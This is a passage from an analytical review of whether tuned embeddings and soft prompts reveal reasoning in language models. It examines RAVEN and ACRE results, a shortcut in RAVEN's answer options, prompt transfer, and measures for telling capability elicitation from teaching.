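The text version has the same defect, because Gendron and colleagues wrote their descriptions from the data that RAVEN provides about each picture and kept the original answer options. The trick may even be easier in text, because a model can count how often "large" occurs without recognizing sizes in a picture. An attention layer computes averages, so it seems well suited to finding the most common value. Yun and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew of RAVEN's defects and used the original version because Gendron and colleagues had.

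The near-perfect RAVEN scores therefore don't show whether the model compared the rows of the grid or used the trick. One could find out by deleting the eight patterns and tuning the table on the options alone. If accuracy stayed high, the RAVEN result would be very weak evidence of reasoning. Neither paper reports this control.

Another possible control is the version of RAVEN without options, where the model has to describe the missing picture instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4 scored 69.7% with options and 41.0% without. The drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the trick, since options also make a question easier in legitimate ways. Both papers ran their RAVEN tuning experiments only on the version with options.

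The defect also affects how to interpret the shuffled-answer experiment. Shuffling removes the trick as well as the real rules, because the right letter no longer belongs to the option with the most common properties. If the other layouts have the same kind of options, a table could learn the trick from center-single and use it on them. The small gap suggests that this added little, but 80 puzzles may be enough to learn such a simple trick. That would explain the saving in training data even if the model could not reason about the grid.

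ACRE does not have this problem, because its three possible answers are the same for every puzzle.

### Training on codes and testing on words

Gendron and colleagues also made a version of each puzzle set with codes instead of words. In RAVEN, a large white hexagon becomes (D, J, E, B), where the last letter stands for the rotation. In ACRE, each object is a number, and the answers are 2 for on, 0 for off and 1 for undetermined. They trained LLaMA2-7B with LoRA on one version and tested it on both. The table shows accuracy in percent.

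| Training | RAVEN, words | RAVEN, codes | ACRE, words | ACRE, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 11.4 | 24.6 | 0.3 |
| Words | 97.7 | 69.4 | 99.7 | 66.2 |
| Codes | 96.5 | 93.8 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The model trained on RAVEN codes got 96.5% of the word puzzles right, although its training puzzles contained no descriptions of colored shapes in words. Familiarity with those words can't explain this result. The code-trained model also beat the word-trained model on in-center puzzles written in words, by 76.7% to 53.6%, though it did somewhat worse on pictures with four shapes. However, picking the most common properties works just as well with codes as with words, so the model may have learned this shortcut from the codes and applied it to the words.

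The ACRE results are lower but more informative, because both the descriptions and the answers change between the two versions and there are no options to compare. Scores of 56.8% and 66.2% are well above guessing, so some of what the model learned about the task must be independent of the vocabulary. Transfer did not work in both directions for every model. The first LLaMA, trained on ACRE codes, scored only 8.1% on the puzzles in words.

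LoRA can transfer between vocabularies because it changes the blocks, which process words and codes alike. Tuning an embedding table allows much less transfer, because training on the code (D, J, E, B) leaves the row for "hexagon" almost unchanged. Any improvement could transfer only through tokens that occur in both versions, which in RAVEN are mainly the instruction and the answer letters. Tuning the table on codes and testing it on puzzles written in words would therefore show how much of the improvement comes from the instruction, whose rows act like a soft prompt. Yun and colleagues do not describe such a test.

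### Soft prompts as a starting point for other tasks

Research on transferring soft prompts goes back to *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021), which trained a prompt on one task and used it as the starting point for training on another. Yun and colleagues later did much the same with embedding tables. *SPoT* tested all 160 combinations of 16 source tasks and 10 target tasks on a T5 model with 220 million parameters. Picking the best source prompt for each target raised the average score from 74.7 to 80.7.

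The gains depended heavily on the source. The table shows average scores on SuperGLUE for the same model.

| Source of the starting prompt | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6 |
| Ordinary web text | 67.7 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.6 |
| The eight tasks of GLUE, an older benchmark | 73.2 |
| Web text and 55 labelled datasets together | 67.9 |
| Six commonsense datasets | 64.0 |

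The prompt from web text is a rough counterpart to the shuffled-answer control, since it had a long period of training but no labelled examples. It added only 1.1 points, compared with 6.0 for the MNLI prompt. On these tasks, then, the correct answers seem to have taught the prompt something that was useful elsewhere. (The paper's headline gain of 10.1 points includes 3.5 points from training for longer.)

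Vu and colleagues also measured how similar the trained prompts were and found that prompts for the same type of task mostly grouped together. The prompts for QNLI and SQuAD were not particularly similar, although QNLI's creators built it from SQuAD. QNLI involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, while SQuAD is a question-answering dataset. The prompts apparently depended more on the type of task than on the texts, which is roughly the opposite of what Yun and colleagues found for RAVEN. This may be partly because a soft prompt leaves the embeddings of ordinary words unchanged, so it has less scope than an embedding table to adapt to a vocabulary.

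Similarity between prompts only moderately predicted which ones would help, with a statistically significant correlation with the gain on four of the ten target tasks. Mixing many tasks also weakened the result, as the score for the 55 datasets shows. *CrossPT* (2025), which trains a shared set of prompts for several tasks, describes the same difficulty of capturing what tasks have in common while limiting interference between them.

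None of these experiments shows that a prompt works on a new task without further training. SPoT always trained the prompt further on the target task, as *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) also points out. In the experiment with 160 combinations, this training took 100,000 steps. A better starting prompt can speed up learning or keep it from getting stuck, even if that prompt does not solve the new task.

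### Moving a prompt to another model

A soft prompt is a set of numbers fitted to one model's embedding space, so it probably won't work in an unrelated model. *Don't Start Over* (2026) deals with companies that keep a personal soft prompt for each user and want to change the underlying model. Its method trains an adapter on a sample of users to convert the old prompts into prompts for the new model.

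Prompts may transfer between closely related models without an adapter. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model, find objects in unusual pictures such as aerial photographs and medical scans. Training used only ten labelled images per prompt in each of 20 subject areas. The prompts raised detection scores as much as the best LoRA did, to 14.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. A set of prompts moved unchanged to the newer Qwen3.5-9B improved that model's score by 0.8 points.

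That is weak evidence of transfer. The paper advises treating differences of less than about one point on a single dataset as ties, because results varied by 20% to 28% between training runs. An average over many datasets is more reliable, but the transferred prompts also had an advantage, because the researchers chose between two positions for the vectors on each dataset using the results on the test images. The task is also recognition rather than reasoning.

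### Trained vectors on other subjects and harder problems

Some vectors work on new tests without further training. Kang and colleagues report that TTSV vectors trained on MATH500 improved results on the AMC competition by 20%. But vectors could transfer in this way without giving the model a general ability. If they mainly compensate for a bad prompt format, as the plain-text results of Kim and colleagues suggest, they should help on any mathematics test that uses the same format.

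Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, ran a cleaner test of transfer. They trained a single new embedding and froze everything else. Their models, smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, normally produce a marker when they finish reasoning, just before answering. The method replaces this marker with the new token, so the model must keep reasoning. They started with a copy of the embedding for "Wait" and trained it with reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics questions.

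Inserting the ordinary word "Wait" is a natural control, because it also makes the model continue. The table shows the gain in percentage points over letting the model stop on its own, with up to three forced continuations. The GSM8K test here is a corrected version of the usual one, and Big-Bench Hard covers logic, language and common sense instead of mathematics.

| Test | Qwen 1.5B, "Wait" | Qwen 1.5B, trained | Qwen 7B, "Wait" | Qwen 7B, trained | Llama 8B, "Wait" | Llama 8B, trained |
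|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.1 | +5.6 | +2.9 | +6.1 | +6.5 | +15.4 |
| MATH500 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +3.5 | +6.5 | +10.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard | +1.9 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +3.7 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| AIME24 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +5.6 |
| AIME25 | +0.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

On Big-Bench Hard, the trained token helped all three models, but most of the gain on the two Qwen models came from continuing to reason, which "Wait" achieves without training. Training itself added 0.1 and 0.9 points on those models, both within the margin of error. It clearly helped outside mathematics only on Llama, where it added 1.7 points, compared with 8.9 on GSM8K. The embedding therefore learned something largely specific to mathematics, or even to easier mathematics problems.

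Formatting also accounted for nearly two thirds of the 1.5B model's apparent gain on GSM8K. The training rewarded the model for putting its final answer in a box as well as for getting it right, and the trained model boxed its answers more often. When Ringel and colleagues scored it with a program that looks for a boxed answer, the trained token appeared to add 14.8 points. When a second language model checked the answers that the program could not find, the gain fell to 5.6 points.

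The AIME results are the clearest failure, except for Llama's on AIME24. Ringel and colleagues point out that the models already write very long solutions to these problems, so making them continue changes less. TTSV also failed to improve the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on AIME24. The model solved two of the 30 problems both with and without the vectors, even though Kang and colleagues had tuned them on that test. Its MATH500 score, by contrast, rose by 29 points. The 7B version solved seven AIME24 problems with the vectors, up from four without them.

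A soft prompt also has more chances to do harm in a long solution. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* traced how much the prompt influenced different parts of a solution and found that it could help or disrupt the later steps. The paper's method detects when the prompt is having a harmful influence on a given problem and weakens parts of the trained prompt for that problem, which improved results on several models.

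## Whether the gains count as reasoning

Poor transfer is strong evidence that a model isn't an abstract reasoner if such a reasoner must handle new tasks unaided, but much weaker evidence if it may adapt to each task first. Gendron and colleagues and Yun and colleagues disagree more about whether to allow this adaptation than about any measurement.

### What each side requires

Gendron and colleagues ask whether language models can generalize broadly, which means handling a large range of tasks "without human intervention", including situations the system's builders did not foresee. Yun and colleagues read this as requiring zero-shot success, and think it is too strict to expect a reasoner to do any task on any input without adapting.

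In their 2023 paper, Gendron and colleagues also reported training LLaMA2-7B on RAVEN. They did not take its high score as evidence of general reasoning ability, because accuracy fell sharply on new layouts. In their view, training had made the model insensitive to how a puzzle was written but had not given it other reasoning abilities. The model could apply a familiar rule to new symbols but had more trouble combining rules in new ways. Presumably they would count a trained model as reasoning if what it learned carried over to new kinds of puzzles.

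The results of Yun and colleagues do not contradict this, since familiarity with the words accounted for most of what carried over between layouts. The remaining dispute is whether needing new input vectors for every task is itself a failure of reasoning.

### A rule engine with the wrong input

Yun and colleagues compare the language model to AI systems of the 1990s, which often kept their facts in an SQL database or their rules in PROLOG, a programming language for logic. Most people would call such rules abstract and the system's use of them reasoning. Yet the system would fail on rules written in Python. Yun and colleagues argue that its dependence on one format results from its abstraction. A rule engine can draw conclusions about any subject because its operations depend only on the form of the rules.

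The comparison suits the picture experiments best, because LLaMA2-7B never received a vision transformer's output in pretraining. It suits text ACRE less well, because a sentence such as "A gray cube in rubber is visible" is ordinary English, if slightly odd, and the model was trained on English. If the frozen blocks could already do the inference and only needed familiar input, we would expect plain English to be enough.

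A format converter is also made differently from a tuned embedding table. A programmer can translate a rule from Python into PROLOG without knowing the answer to any query, and the translated rule keeps its meaning. Tuning relies on the answers and may not preserve what "cyan" means.

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that tuned embeddings may encode some task-specific processing. They add in a footnote that high scores after tuning do not necessarily mean that a model has general abstract reasoning in a cognitive sense. They say researchers would need a better theory to distinguish such reasoning from a better fit between the input and the model's existing abilities.

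### Dennett's thermostat

Yun and colleagues take their other argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined granting a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. These beliefs have so little content that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to other devices. A richer system is harder to move because its internal states suit a particular environment, but it can detect changes in that environment and respond appropriately. Yun and colleagues conclude that adapting is part of human-like intelligence, so zero-shot transfer is the wrong test for it.

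Dennett's passage supports a narrower conclusion, because the richer system he describes detects the change through its own senses. In tuning, an optimizer outside the model compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the vectors. A model that works out a new task from the examples in its prompt comes closer to what Dennett had in mind, but untuned LLaMA2-7B failed to do this on the puzzles.

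Tuning the embedding table is also like connecting a thermostat to a new input device, which in Dennett's account is easy only because the thermostat is so simple. If the same frozen blocks can solve causal puzzles and learn words from pictures once each task has its own input layer, that is a reason to call the blocks abstract, but not to call them intelligent in Dennett's sense. Yun and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe thermostats as simpler but perhaps more abstract than human minds. They also note that Dennett's argument would apply equally to training the whole network.

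They advise deciding why the question matters before trying to answer it. If the aim is to learn how human-like a model is, the model should be allowed to adapt. Someone who wants a system that works on many tasks without extra effort has good reason to care about zero-shot scores, and would welcome a design as adaptable as the thermostat's.

### Why the table cannot solve a puzzle by itself

Two small puzzles in the style of ACRE illustrate the best reason to credit the frozen blocks with the solution. In the first, a red cube turns the light on and a blue cube leaves it off. In the second, the red cube leaves it off and the blue cube turns it on. The question in both is whether the light is on or off with the red cube alone, so the answer is "on" for the first puzzle and "off" for the second.

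The two texts contain exactly the same tokens, and only the places of "on" and "off" differ. With $t_i$ for the tokens of one puzzle and $t'_i$ for those of the other, every possible embedding table $E$ gives

$$\sum_i E[t_i] = \sum_i E[t'_i].$$

LLaMA2-7B uses word order only inside its transformer blocks, so the embedding table supplies the same collection of vectors for both puzzles. A system that only added up a score for each token would give both puzzles the same answer and get at least one wrong. To get both right, the model has to connect "on" with "red" in one puzzle and with "blue" in the other, which only the blocks can do.

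However, random blocks can also connect tokens. They did so in Zhong and Andreas's retrieval task, which requires much the same operation as finding the light's state for the red cube. The argument therefore establishes where the model combines the facts, but not that pretraining taught the blocks to do it or that they could do it for a different kind of puzzle.

It also leaves open what the blocks compute, since the shortcut through RAVEN's answer options means combining many tokens as well.

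### Three claims about a tuned model

People who say that tuning "reveals reasoning" may mean that the model can compute the answers, that pretraining gave it this ability, or that the ability is general. Each of these can be true without the others. A random network that learns to look up values can compute the answers without pretraining, and a model could learn something from text that helps with only one kind of puzzle.

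High scores on new puzzles are direct evidence that the model can compute the answers. This evidence is strong for ACRE, especially given its different kinds of question. Some ask about an object that appeared alone, some require the model to combine observations or ignore a misleading one, and some can't be settled from the observations. Gendron and colleagues found that GPT models reasoning step by step on text ACRE were biased towards this last kind, which a model can get right by answering "undetermined" too readily. A model with such a bias couldn't score near 100%, because that requires getting every kind of question right.

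The evidence on whether pretraining supplied the ability comes from comparisons with random blocks, mostly in small networks. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) adapted a much larger network, Olmo3-7B, to GSM8K with methods that ranged from written prompts to fine-tuning. Their best accuracy starting from random weights was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

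That is a huge difference, and some of the methods change the model's weights, which gave the random network more freedom than embedding-table tuning would. But GSM8K problems are written in English, so a network that starts from random weights has to learn the language from mathematics exercises before it can solve any of them. The gap therefore reflects knowledge of English as well as reasoning. ACRE requires far less English, so the gap there could be much smaller.

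Evidence about generality has to come from tasks that the tuning did not cover. The transfer tests on RAVEN, including the one with shuffled labels, gave little evidence that a tuned table unlocks a general ability. A less demanding standard would not require a new task. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as behavior that stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes to the wording of questions and prompts. Yun and colleagues used one prompt template per task, so their results do not show whether a tuned table meets even this standard. It might fail simply because a new template contained words whose embeddings were never adjusted during training.

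### How much training the skill took

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created ARC, proposed defining intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Gendron and colleagues). The amount of training matters under this definition, which accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how difficult the generalization is.

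By this definition, a near-perfect score on ACRE shows skill. The less experience a system needs to reach that score, the more intelligence the score shows, and ACRE provides 24,000 training puzzles. The generalization was also easy, because the test puzzles came from the same source as the training puzzles. The method also needs a separate table for each task, so it is hard to claim that it covers "a scope of tasks".

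The RAVEN result looks better under Chollet's definition, since 80 puzzles from a new layout produced a large improvement even after training on shuffled answers. That earlier training still counts as experience, because it evidently helped. Pretraining doesn't count in the model's favor either, since the definition adjusts for both prior knowledge and experience. The definition is therefore more useful for comparing systems with the same background than for deciding whether one system is intelligent.

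Learning from examples in the prompt involves much less experience. Gendron and colleagues varied the number of solved examples and found that adding more hardly helped most untuned models. GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-3, kept improving on a test of list functions and reached about 60% with 16 examples. On PVR, Text-Davinci-3 reached only 26% with 12 examples.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure something related, the amount of information that has to be added to a model. They define the complexity of a task $T$ for a model with weights $\theta$ as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least $\delta$:

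$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program includes whatever adapts the model, such as a compressed prompt, training examples or new weights. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for LLaMA2-7B takes up about 300 times as many bits. So very little information can be enough to get a pretrained model to solve school mathematics problems, and the much larger capacity of trained vectors is not evidence that the task needs that much.

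The two approaches treat training data differently. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the search that produced it. For a short prompt selected using thousands of labelled problems, their measure would count only the prompt, while Chollet's would also count the problems. Their numbers are also upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case.

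### What a low score leaves open

A low zero-shot score does not limit how well a model can do after tuning that takes little compute. An evaluator who tested untuned LLaMA2-7B on text ACRE might have reported that it was incapable of causal reasoning. Anyone with the weights and labelled puzzles could then have made it nearly perfect on the task by tuning its embedding table.

This matters because decisions increasingly depend on such scores. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that regulatory attention and government grants have helped make capability evaluation an important subfield of machine learning. A company that wants a model to work without extra effort can take the zero-shot score at face value, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could do something harmful has to consider what somebody else could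 do with it later.

Training can also hide an ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that seemed to have lost an ability after fine-tuning. Further training on part of the original data brought it back with few examples. These were controlled experiments, but they show the same gap between what a model does when tested and what it can do after a little more training.

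One response is to tune the model as part of the evaluation. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two common methods. Developers can prompt a version of the model they have trained only to be helpful, which lets them test many abilities with one model. They can also fine-tune the model for a particular task, which can mean training any part of it, including a soft prompt.

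Failure after tuning does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because training can miss vectors that would have worked. An evaluator can report only what tuning achieved with a stated number of examples, trained parameters and training steps. The method also requires labelled answers or some other measure of success. A program can generate as many ACRE puzzles with solutions as needed, but evaluators have no such supply for many of the tasks that worry them.

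### Prompt length as a measure of distance

In May 2025, an independent researcher proposed making the amount of tuning itself the measurement. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, asks how many trained vectors a frozen model needs before it shows a given behavior. If $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on data $D$ with the best soft prompt of $n$ vectors that training finds, the distance to a loss of $T$ is

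$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{n : L(M,D,n) \le T\}.$$

If one vector is enough, the behavior is close to what the model already does. If no number is enough, the behavior may be out of reach of anything that enters through the input. Many tasks have no natural threshold $T$, so Nordby mostly looks for the length at which another vector stops helping:

$$S(M,D) = \min\{n : L(M,D,n) - L(M,D,n+1) \le \epsilon\}.$$

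(The formula in the paper subtracts the losses in the opposite order, so that any improvement would count as having stopped.)

The experiments used small Pythia models. The table shows the loss at each prompt length, and lower is better.

| Model and task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| 410M, repeat a nine-token phrase | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
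| 410M, find a path on a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| 160M, predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 410M, predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

With a threshold of 0.01, repeating one token takes at most four prompt vectors, and repeating the longer phrase takes between 17 and 64. The last row is a useful control because pretraining had already optimized the model to predict this kind of text. A prompt should therefore not improve its predictions, and the one tested did not.

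The model's chess results kept improving well beyond 64 vectors. The loss was 0.92 with 512 vectors and 0.91 with 1,024, yet the model still struggled to write legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model had no real ability to play, only components that a long prompt could use to imitate the appearance of a game record. That is plausible, but prompt length alone can't confirm it. For this model, 1,024 vectors contain nearly 800,000 numbers, enough to store a good deal about common chess moves.

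Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA and prefix-tuning because the latter two change the model's internal operation and might add an ability it did not have. Soft prompts reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, since Genewein and colleagues got near-optimal coin predictions from an untrained transformer with just six vectors. Any fixed cutoff for "close" is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

Counting trained numbers, or bits, would be a fairer way to compare models than counting vectors, because vector size can differ between models. Training one vector reduced the loss for repeating a token to 1.81 on the 70-million-parameter model and to 0.158 on the 410-million-parameter model. This suggests that the behavior is easier to reach in the larger model, but that model's vector also has twice as many numbers to train.

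The measured distance also depends on the optimizer. On the grid task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, which Nordby attributes to stopping training early for lack of computing power. All the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. Training was also sensitive to its settings, and the right settings may change with the task and the length of the prompt.

By this measure, finding objects in aerial or industrial photographs is very close to what Qwen3-VL-8B already does, because one to three vectors were enough to match LoRA. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* takes this as a sign that the model already had the knowledge and needed the right question. The paper supports this by having the model describe in words what the trained vectors led it to look for. Used as a prompt, that description did about as well as the best automatic prompt search, which scored 12.5,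 compared with 14.2 for the vectors. Information that fits into a sentence is unlikely to be a new skill. On a set of dental images, every method scored about zero, as one would expect if the model had no relevant knowledge to elicit.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. An ability that appears with a trained input vector fits both definitions, because the vector works as a prompt but comes from explicit training.

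Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the same difficulty as the ACRE case: a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical zero-shot scores, and both can improve with training. They propose to measure how much useful information the model takes from the training answers. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th example just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The excess description length is

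$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

A model might start by guessing among RAVEN's eight options, with a loss of 3 bits per answer, and end up making no mistakes. The sum is 240 bits if the model guesses for 80 puzzles before it learns to solve them, and 12,000 bits if it guesses for 4,000. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but the 240-bit case looks more like elicitation. If the training answers are random, the expected sum is zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps on new examples.

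Donoway and colleagues also consider how the sum grows. For a latent ability, they expect each additional example to add less than the one before. When a model has to learn several new components before it can solve anything, the contribution per example can rise at first. They report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100, and made teaching look like elicitation.

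*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A single soft-prompt vector for LLaMA2-7B already has 4,096 numbers, and a tuned embedding table has far more. Improving a model by tuning that many numbers is weaker evidence of elicitation than improving it by tuning a few dozen would be.

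In discussing small amounts of data, Donoway and colleagues argue that one yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a task. A surprising label can do this, but these are rare by definition, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average. The limit of 240 bits for 80 RAVEN answers therefore still holds on average.

Learning the answer format also adds to the sum, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, but this would not remove the effect of familiar words. After tuning on shuffled RAVEN answers, the reasoning would appear to have become more latent by this measure, even though the model had only become more familiar with the vocabulary and the format.

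The measure also doesn't account for how a model arrives at its predictions, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learned after a few dozen puzzles to find the solution by counting across RAVEN's answer options, without reasoning through the puzzle, would have a low EDL and a near-perfect score. It would therefore look like a clear case of elicitation.
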